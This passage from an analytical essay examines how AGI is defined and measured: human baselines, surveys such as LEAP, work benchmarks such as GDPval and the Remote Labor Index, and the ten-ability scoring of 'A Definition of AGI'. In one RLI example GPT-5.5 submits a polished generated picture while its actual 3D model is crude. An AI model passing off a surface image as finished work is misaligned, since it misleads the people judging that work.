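Burnell and colleagues propose profiling a system on ten faculties, and they describe one above the median in all ten as matching at least 50 percent of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people the system beats at memory are not all the same people it beats at reasoning. If each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, a system exactly at the median in everything would equal or beat only one person in 11 on all ten. To equal or beat half of all people on all ten, it would have to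 reach about the 86th percentile in each faculty, or the 93rd if the faculties were independent.

A rule that requires a system to reach the median skilled level at every task compares that system with a team of specialists. That may be the right comparison for judging whether AI could replace a whole workforce, but it is a poor test of whether a system is as capable as a person, since almost every person would fail it.

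### How testers measure human performance, and what goes wrong

Using any of these comparators requires recruiting people and giving them the tasks, as the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 did. The human baseline depends heavily on who takes part. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, recruited high-school students, PhD students and engineers as separate groups. Reporting each group's results separately shows which groups a model has outperformed, which a pooled average would hide.

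Small samples give unreliable baselines. With the standard deviation of 15 used above, the average score of five people has a margin of error of about 13 points, compared with 3 points for 100 people. *HumanVQA* audited image benchmarks and found that 28 percent of the reports gave a human score without the number of participants, so readers of those reports can't calculate the margin of error.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build other AI agents, had two people attempt each task. Its AI agent did worse than the better of the two on most tasks. The better of two randomly chosen people is, on average, at the 67th percentile of their group, so an agent can do worse than that person and still do better than a typical participant.

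Pay affects how hard participants try. Participants paid a flat fee earn as much for careless answers as for careful ones, so a low human score may reflect boredom more than difficulty. A bonus for correct answers would probably raise the score. *HumanVQA* used attention checks to catch careless participants. Of the 100 people in its main online study, 84 passed all eight checks, and the researchers dropped one person from a follow-up study for clicking through the questions.

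*HumanVQA* also provides the clearest evidence on time limits. It tested 153 people on questions about images from ten benchmarks. Each participant saw some images for 80 milliseconds, too short for most eye movements, and others for as long as they liked. The question came either before or after the image. In the main online study, average accuracy was 67 percent with the brief viewing and the question afterwards, and 81 percent with unlimited viewing and the question first. On one benchmark the gap was 24 points.

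These changes were large enough to reverse some comparisons between AI and people. Of the 20 models the researchers tested, 13 beat people who had only an 80-millisecond glimpse, but only six beat people who knew the question and could take their time. Few benchmark makers would impose such an extreme time limit. The researchers recommend the slower condition as the standard because it is closest to how testers run the models.

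Even that condition can underestimate people. The published human score on V\*, a benchmark that asks about small details in large images, is 99 percent. The *HumanVQA* participants reached 61 percent at best, although they had just two answers to choose from. They couldn't zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on their screens. A model may therefore outscore people on such a task only because it could see the images in more detail.

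Rules about tools vary just as widely. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of short problems that most people find easy, participants could use pen and paper or a plain scratchpad but no calculator or web search. *AwarenessBench* allowed calculators and banned AI. *AppSci-Bench* let participants use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant, within a soft limit of four hours. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR used baselines for six research tasks from people who had eight hours and could use AI tools. METR warns that these human scores may be too high as a result.

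Whether the scores of people using AI tools set too high a baseline depends on what the comparison is for. Morris and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. It makes sense to compare a self-driving car's safety with that of a person using modern driver-assistance technology, because that is who would otherwise be driving. The drawback is that the baseline is no longer purely human. A threshold based on people working with Claude Opus 4.8 is partly a named-model threshold, and if testers repeat the study with a newer assistant, the "human" score will rise even though the people haven't changed.

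Benchmark makers can also raise the human score by choosing which questions to keep. Four people attempted each of the 315 candidate problems for *Humanity's First Exam*, and 80.3 percent of their answers were correct. The makers then kept only the 251 problems that at least three of the four had solved, and the final test has 136 problems. Human accuracy is 90.8 percent on both the 251 and the final 136, so this filter explains essentially the whole rise.

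Removing such problems is reasonable because some were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the test is meant to contain only easy ones. But the 90.8 percent comes from the same answers that decided which problems stayed. Some problems stayed because their four solvers were lucky, so a new group would probably score somewhat lower.

### Does "human-level" have a fixed reference point?

Majumdar argues that "human-level intelligence" can't define AGI. People differ from one another, and there is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into one score and no standard limit on time or computation, so the claim that a system "performs at the level of a human" has no definite meaning.

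Majumdar adds that even a representative human baseline wouldn't establish generality, because people are not general themselves. Human abilities suit a narrow range of natural and cultural circumstances. People fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and manage everyday conversation only because they have so much experience of it. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) makes the same point with a story in which a company unveils a new AI. It fails the first two tasks a visitor tries, and its creators explain that it is human-level and most people can't do those tasks either.

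Majumdar supports the first part of this argument by proving that a different mix of tasks can reverse a verdict, and concludes from this that there is no absolute notion of AGI. The proof is sound, but it applies to any test of competence. A driving test that consisted entirely of parallel parking would pass different people from one held entirely on a motorway, but "competent driver" still has a meaning because the licensing authority fixes the test. A definition of AGI can do the same by naming a population and a set of tasks, such as the median score of adults with a secondary education on 500 listed problems. Majumdar's framework allows this, since it requires a performance threshold but doesn't restrict where the number comes from. The argument therefore works only against uses of "human-level" that leave these details unspecified.

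The second part of the argument confuses the level of performance a definition requires with the range of tasks it covers. People can provide a score to beat without being general themselves, because breadth has to come from the choice of tasks. *Human ≠ AGI* gives a good reason not to treat "human-level" and "general" as synonyms, but a definition can require both.

A definition of "human-level" has to specify the test conditions as well as the population and the tasks. *HumanVQA* used one set of questions and tested the same people under all four viewing conditions, yet their average accuracy varied by 14 points. Majumdar's resource budget partly covers test conditions. The definition also needs a date, because schooling and tools change what a typical adult can do.

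The choice of tasks remains the weakest point. Aguilera Briones observes that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party claiming success chooses the set. That party can also widen or narrow it after seeing the results. A fixed reference point is possible, but only if the population, tasks and conditions are written down before anyone tests the system.

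## Can performance at paid work set the bar?

Defining AGI by performance at paid work limits a company's freedom to pick tasks that suit its system, because employers and customers have already decided which tasks are worth paying for. It also addresses whether a machine could do someone's job, which is what many people most want to know about AGI. But paid work ranges from roofing to tax law, so the definition still has to specify which work counts, how much of it the system must be able to do, at what cost and in which year.

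### What OpenAI's charter leaves open

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in 2026 put less weight on AGI.

"Most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages, and the choice matters because so much work is physical. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings, and that these tasks take up 34 percent of working hours. Robots and language models together could do tasks that take up about 80 percent. If the two sets of tasks barely overlap, language models alone cover about 46 percent of hours, just short of "most". Their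 share of wages is probably higher, since workers whose tasks robots can do tend to earn less. A system without a body might therefore qualify by wages but not by hours. It would also have to outperform people at this work, and Anthropic's figures show only that machines can do it.

The charter sets no limit on cost, so a robot that did a job superbly at ten times the human wage would count toward AGI, even though few employers would use it. Anthropic finds that robots are cost-competitive for only 0.3 percent of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent if prices kept falling at past rates.

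The year matters because automation lowers the price of the work it takes over. Suppose AI can do $60 worth of every $100 of paid work, and automation then cuts the price of that work by 90 percent. If nothing else changes, the automated work is now worth $6 out of $46, or 13 percent of the total. At the new prices, the system can no longer do most of the valuable work, even though its abilities haven't changed.

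A definition can avoid this problem by fixing the year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of AI researchers, required machines to do over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The tasks came from O\*NET, a US database of occupations.

If the definition fixes a year, machines could meet it by mastering the jobs of 2019 and still be useless at those of 2030. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, doubt this would happen with AI. Electronic calculators replaced human calculators but couldn't do the jobs those people moved on to, because the devices had no general cognitive skills. An AI that could do all current remote work, without being specially tuned for those jobs, would probably have such skills and could learn new jobs too. This argument is reasonable for a single system,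 but it doesn't apply to the 2019 survey's definition, which machines can meet "collectively", for instance with a separate specialist program for each task.

### Two survey questions 69 years apart

In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. It was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, and they reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024; journal version 2025).

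One question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions excluded work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and both included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

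Respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve for HLMI, based on answers from 1,714 people, reached 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047. The average curve for full automation, based on answers from 774 people, reached 10 percent in 2037 and 50 percent in 2116.

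The order of these dates makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, yet the survey's date for it is 69 years later. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because it also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to the 2016 survey gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years.

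Sarma and colleagues treat full automation as including adoption by businesses, but this explains the gap only if many respondents ignored the instruction to disregard adoption. Grace and colleagues consider that possible. They also suggest that respondents may have considered physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. The survey offers some evidence against this second explanation. When asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose ones in computing and mathematics, followed by science.

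Only the HLMI question also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That could explain the 69-year gap only if respondents expected an enormous disruption. The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an especially difficult occupation themselves. People who have just thought about hard cases may give later dates than people who see only the phrase "every task". The survey can't confirm this, because the two questions differed in several ways.

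The format of the answers also affects the forecast, even when the definition stays the same. Half the respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. The first group's answers imply a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years (about 2040), and the second group's within 34 years (about 2057). This 17-year gap is slightly larger than the ten to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues give for such framing effects. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight, and Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate.

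The same label can also cover different definitions. Sarma and colleagues take their definition of HLMI from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which machines must "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Beside it they give Grace and colleagues' date, which is for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, a much higher bar.

The survey's dates also reflect what researchers expected in 2023, and some of those expectations were too cautious. Respondents thought AI would need about 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. The AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture that Genewein and colleagues describe appeared about three years after the survey.

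### What LEAP asked in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the round that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Its definition of AGI specifies most of what the charter leaves open. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every primarily non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

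| Definition | Work covered | Human standard | Cost limit | Year of the human standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | "Most economically valuable work" | "Humans" | None | Not stated |
| HLMI | Every task | "Human workers" | Below human cost | Not stated |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | "Human workers" | Below human cost | Not stated |
| 2019 survey | Over 90% of tasks in O\*NET | Median person paid to do the task | None | 2019 |
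| LEAP | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | 2025 |

Under LEAP's definition, a system can fail a tenth of the tasks in an occupation but must pass in every occupation. A single occupation where AI systems fall short could therefore delay AGI by this definition for years, much as one old video game has delayed the resolution of Metaculus' weak AGI question.

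Under a different definition in a footnote to the same post, a commercial system counts as AGI once it beats "top human performance" on the great majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher human standard, since the top performer is well above the 90th percentile, but it has no cost limit and would let a system fail at a whole occupation. Panelists probably saw the more detailed criteria in the main text, so a reader who quotes the footnote would be attaching the survey's dates to another definition.

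The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median date of 2047.

News reports can easily drop the "if". The experts' overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, because 0.8 × 62.5 is 50. Since 62.5 percent is halfway between 50 percent, dated 2050, and 75 percent, dated 2065, the unconditional median is around 2057. This figure is rough because it treats the panel's median answers as one person's forecast.

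A definition that looks easier to meet doesn't guarantee an earlier forecast. LEAP's date is surprisingly late compared with the one for HLMI. LEAP excludes physical work, tolerates some failures and allows a much higher cost, and its panelists had seen more than two further years of progress, all of which should have made their date earlier. But LEAP also requires performance above the 90th percentile, commercial availability and the panel's agreement, which should make the date later. The respondents also differ, since LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists.

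### How much of the gap comes from the definition?

In March 2026, the median on Barnett's Metaculus question was September 2032, about 17 years before the LEAP experts' median. Sarma and colleagues attribute only part of the disagreement about AGI dates to definitions. They expect prediction platforms to give earlier dates than expert surveys because questions need narrower targets to be resolvable. They also warn that technologists may be overrepresented among the platforms' users.

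The same LEAP panel answered several questions, so its forecasts show how much the target alone can matter. One question used METR's time horizon, which measures a model's ability by the length of software task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The median expert gave even odds that AI will manage eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Their AGI dates were about 20 years later. Changing the target within one panel can therefore move the date by more than the gap between LEAP and Metaculus.

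People disagree even when they answer the same question. The public's median for the eight-hour milestone was 2037, nine years after the superforecasters'. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent. A prize problem is a far clearer target than AGI, so vague wording can't explain much of that difference.

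Most of the gap between the LEAP and Metaculus forecasts probably comes from their different definitions. Barnett's Metaculus question requires four demonstrations, whereas LEAP's requires superiority in every office profession. Forecasting skill doesn't seem to explain the gap, since LEAP's superforecasters are much closer to its experts than to the Metaculus crowd. Some of the gap may still reflect who chooses to forecast on Metaculus. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same people to forecast under both definitions.

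LEAP's dates could also be too late for reasons unrelated to wording. Panelists predicted that the longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 would be three to four hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Such a measure can also change, which makes forecasts of it less reliable. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems on two versions of METR's benchmark. If one system's time horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new one, though the sample is small. A forecast could therefore be right under one version and wrong under the next, even if the question's wording stayed the same.

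### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Researchers can also test AI on paid work directly. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Tasks include preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment and writing up an insurance investigation.

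The Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists mainly of projects that freelancers had already completed. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Every project includes a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000.

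| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Typical output | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, designs, video and audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Human comparator | An experienced professional's output | The freelancer's finished product |
| Judges | Experts choose the better output or call a tie | Three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal |
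| Best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of its GDPval comparisons with experts, tied 14 percent and lost 26 percent. With the same share of ties, two equally good workers would each win 43 percent, so parity is a combined win-and-tie rate of 57 percent. GPT-5.2 Pro's rate was 74 percent, which means it was already performing well above the experts on these tasks by February.

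RLI's best score at its launch in October 2025 was 2.5 percent, from an agent called Manus. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects, with a margin of error of about 5 points. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the first figure for Fable 5, 16.1 percent on 218 projects, and explains that US export controls had interrupted the test. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best current system would probably score higher.

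Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5 percent. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first tests had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. The testers had also added a second AI agent that criticized each product and sent it back for revision.

Human parity on RLI lies somewhere between 50 and 100 percent, so Fable 5's score of 15.8 percent can't be read as its percentage of the way to human level either. RLI compares the AI's work with a freelancer's, and two equally good specialists should match or beat each other at least half the time. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how often a second freelancer would match the first. The specialist also changes with each project, so the AI is again being compared with a team.

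RLI also shows why cost belongs in a definition. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, below the median freelance cost of $200. But at Fable 5's 15.8% success rate, a client who had to pay for every failed attempt would spend up to about $950 for each acceptable product, compared with an average of $633 for a freelance project. Many attempts probably finished below the $150 limit, which would make the true figure lower, but the estimate also excludes the time someone spends checking the work. Even at $950, Fable 5 would meet LEAP's limit of five times the human cost, but not HLMI's requirement that machines do the work "more cheaply".

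### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on RLI, so the difference between the benchmarks isn't just due to testing different models. Brand and Burnham attribute such gaps partly to the length of RLI's projects and partly to AI's weakness with images, sound and video. The later RLI results undermine the first explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. Models finished some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, tasks a skilled person does quickly.

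The type of output explains more. When Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations from the first tests, they found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI's products, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. One video ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. The successes included report writing, code for interactive charts, and some audio editing and image generation. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, where language models are strongest.

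The makers' choice of tasks therefore largely determines the result, even when every task is real paid work. GDPval includes only occupations in which people do much of their work digitally. Mazeika and colleagues cut Upwork's 64 categories to 23, removing physical work, projects that required talking to the client, and work that evaluators couldn't easily judge on screen, such as back-end programming. This last exclusion favors visual products, which happen to be hard for AI. Neither benchmark is a random sample of the economy, so neither can show whether a system outperforms people at "most" work.

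The judges may also contribute to the gap. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about whether GDPval's experts judge work as paying customers would or go by superficial qualities. On one RLI project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have missed the flaws in the 3D model.

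AI judges are even less reliable on such work. The Center for AI Safety built one and calibrated it on older models, but it then gave GPT-5.5 17.9 percent, while human evaluators gave it 6.3. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help decide which of two models is better but not whether either had reached human level. An AI also grades the answers in APEX-Agents, a Mercor benchmark with tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, so the same caution applies. That AI checks specific facts against a list, though, which is easier than judging a design. Brand and Burnham gave the benchmark's top score as 30 percent in February 2026, while Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test appears to have changed in between, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

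Outsiders can only partly check RLI. Its makers keep 230 of the 240 projects private so that developers can't train on them, and Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

### From tasks to whole jobs

Both benchmarks give the AI a complete brief and ask for a finished product. Real jobs also involve working out what a client wants, finding the right files among hundreds and responding to feedback. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even an AI with near-perfect scores would change how people work without replacing them. Workers would hand over more of the execution and spend more time planning and checking.

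Epoch AI tried to include more of this context by testing models on its own staff's work. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 percent of the available marks on average. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), tested those two models and four others and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

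Eleven tasks at one research group are weak evidence about nurses or accountants, and the staff were judging possible replacements for themselves. But this test is closer to what the charter and LEAP describe than a comparison of finished documents is. It also shows how much a partial-credit score can differ from a pass rate. If an assistant reliably does two-thirds of a task, a colleague still has to work out which third is missing and do it.

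## Can general ability be scored on one scale?

Tests of paid work show whether a system can produce a finished product, but rarely which ability it lacks when it can't. Psychologists test people for reasoning, memory and other abilities separately, then combine the results into a single figure such as an IQ score. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed doing the same for AI in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They score systems from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 percent means AGI.

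### Ten abilities, ten points each

The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it by applying factor analysis to more than a century of test results. Factor analysis groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, at the bottom. Almost all major IQ tests now follow this structure.

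Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the theory, gave each ten points, and divided those points among narrower skills.

| Ability | Examples of what the system must do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Get top marks in college-level exams for US high-school students; recognize famous people and songs | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Count the letters in a word; find typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
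| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete visual patterns; work out what a character in a story knows | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reorder a list; answer questions about a film up to three hours long | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story or a person's hobby after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
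| Visual processing | Spot physically impossible videos; generate images; solve mazes | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech; speak naturally; keep a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, react and move a mouse pointer as fast as an average educated adult | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing.

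Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. Testers must ask about the earlier material in a new session so that the model can't reread it. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, and Laura Hiscott discuss this failure in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They explain that developers freeze such models after training, so each new session starts without any memory of the last. They expect ordinary engineering to close the other gaps but think this one needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024.

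Many of the points depend on passing a fixed threshold, which can hide progress. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, Khoja and Hiscott report scores of 38.8 percent for GPT-4o, a model released between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 59.7 percent for GPT-5. The threshold is 90 percent, so the improvement earned no points. A system's total could therefore stay flat while its abilities improve, then jump when it passes several thresholds at once.

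The scores also depend on who grades. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to publish their own estimates. Even GPT-5's total appears as both 57 and 58 percent. The 58 percent total probably includes 5 points for working memory instead of 4, since that change reproduces other figures calculated from that total.

In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's score of 57 percent is for a model from August 2025, so it is weak evidence about current systems. Outsiders could grade a newer model, but they couldn't repeat the pattern-completion test exactly, because the researchers keep their two sets of puzzles private.

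In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that the newest models had increased his confidence in this forecast. A system could still reach 95 percent with only half marks in long-term memory storage, if it had full marks in the other nine abilities.

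### Does an average hide a missing ability?

Because each ability is worth at most ten points, superhuman mathematics can't compensate for poor memory. But a system with full marks in nine abilities still scores 90 percent, even if it lacks the tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if the missing ability were memory storage, the system would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

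Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the average. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires enough of every ability, because a weak one limits the others, much as poor working memory limits reasoning. The replacement uses the generalized mean. If the ten scores are fractions s₁ to s₁₀, the generalized mean with exponent p is:

M_p = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

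At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the weakest scores more influence, and as p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, where the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) replaces it.

The generalized mean at p = 0.5 averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. The square roots of GPT-5's scores average 0.708, using the version that totals 58 percent, so its generalized mean is 0.708², or 50 percent. At p = 0, the scores are multiplied together, so the zero for memory storage would make the result zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth, which gives 16 percent. At p = −1, the result rounds to zero.

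To avoid choosing a single exponent p, Fourati plots the generalized mean for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve, called the area under the curve (AUC). GPT-5's curve averages about 46 percent between p = 0 and p = 1, but only about 1 percent between p = −1 and p = 0. Over the whole range, GPT-5 averages about 24 percent and GPT-4 averages 7 percent.

The second column of figures below repeats the calculation with zeros replaced by 1 percent instead of one millionth. The third column uses Fourati's example of a hypothetical model that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30 percent for memory storage.

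| Exponent | GPT-5, as published by Fourati | GPT-5, with zeros replaced by 1% | GPT-5, with 30% for memory storage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 1 (ordinary average) | 58% | 58% | 61% |
| p = 0.5 | 50% | 52% | 58% |
| p = 0 (geometric mean) | 16% | 39% | 55% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 21% | 53% |
| p = −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 9% | 50% |
| AUC | 24% | 36% | 55% |

GPT-5's published AUC therefore depends heavily on the number that replaces zero. Fourati chose one millionth as small enough not to affect the scores, but using 1 percent instead raises the AUC by half. The scoring is too coarse to justify either number, since its smallest step is one point, or 10 percent of an ability. The broader finding is more secure, because GPT-5 scores well below its ordinary average with either number.

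In the third column, improving the weakest ability adds three points to the average but more than doubles the AUC. Fourati considers this an advantage, because removing a bottleneck should help with everything that depends on it.

Only some missing abilities are bottlenecks. Someone who can't form lasting memories needs help with most of daily life, but a deaf person can be an excellent lawyer or physicist. If each had full marks in the other nine abilities, both would have an average of 90 percent and an AUC of about 38 percent. Such a low AUC is reasonable for the person without lasting memories, but few people would say the deaf physicist lacks general intelligence. A better rule would set minimum scores only for abilities that other tasks depend on, though researchers would first have to identify those abilities.

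Fourati offers two kinds of evidence for the stricter measure. The first is that people's mental abilities are correlated, but this doesn't show that a machine's are. The second is that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract reasoning, and these scores are closer to GPT-5's AUC of 24 percent than to its average of 58 percent. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other, and an easier reasoning test would have matched the ordinary average instead.

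The choice of mean makes no difference at 100 percent. No ability can score above full marks, so a system reaches 100 percent only with full marks in all ten, and every generalized mean is then 100 percent. Fourati's objection therefore applies to claims about partial progress, such as that GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI, and to forecasts with a lower threshold, such as Khoja's, but it doesn't affect the definition of AGI.

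### Would a well-educated adult score 100 percent?

Most people probably wouldn't score 100 percent on the test. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that this score represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything the test covers, not simply someone with a college degree. The total also combines several human standards. Full marks for completing patterns require a score at the 90th percentile of people, while full marks on the speed tests require only the average of well-educated adults.

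One point is for generating short videos, such as a grizzly bear catching a fish. No person can do this without equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that image generation has no direct human equivalent, but include it as evidence that a system can turn an abstract idea into something visual. That may be a useful ability to test, but it makes "well-educated adult" a less accurate description of the threshold.

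A human baseline would show how far the definition's AGI threshold is from actual human performance. Burnell and colleagues list the definition among efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Some of its thresholds come from human scores, including 86 percent on a logic test, but nobody has published total scores for a group of educated adults who took all the tests. If their median total were 85 percent, a system scoring 90 percent would outscore most of them but still fall short of AGI.

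The equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. If those three abilities counted for half the total, GPT-5 would score 68 percent. If they were combined into one of eight equally weighted abilities, GPT-5 would score 47 percent. The 21-point difference comes entirely from grouping and weighting the same test results differently.

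Other researchers have chosen different abilities and weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory, but gives half the weight to one category covering sensing and movement because of the body's importance in human thought. A system with perfect reasoning and language that could not sense or move would score 50 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten abilities to two, accumulated knowledge and reasoning about new problems, because a simpler model suits its study of how AI use could affect human thinking.

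CHC theory makes it harder to choose abilities to suit a particular system. Aguilera Briones notes that its structure predates the dispute about AGI, so nobody can quietly drop an ability after seeing that a system lacks it. The weights and the AI versions of the tests don't have the same protection, because AI researchers chose them later.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

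A person's score on a short reasoning test predicts how they will do on many other mental tests. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that this may not hold for AI, and give this as a reason for weighting all ten abilities equally. GPT-4, for example, scored 8 out of 10 for general knowledge and 0 for reasoning, a combination that would be very surprising in a person.

Researchers identified the CHC abilities through factor analysis, which groups tests whose scores rise and fall together among people. The same tests might form different groups among AI systems. *A Definition of AGI* cites studies in which many AI abilities improve with the amount of computation used in training. Those results suggest that larger models tend to be better at many things, but they don't show that AI abilities divide into the same ten groups. To find out, researchers would have to give the full set of tests to many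 different models.

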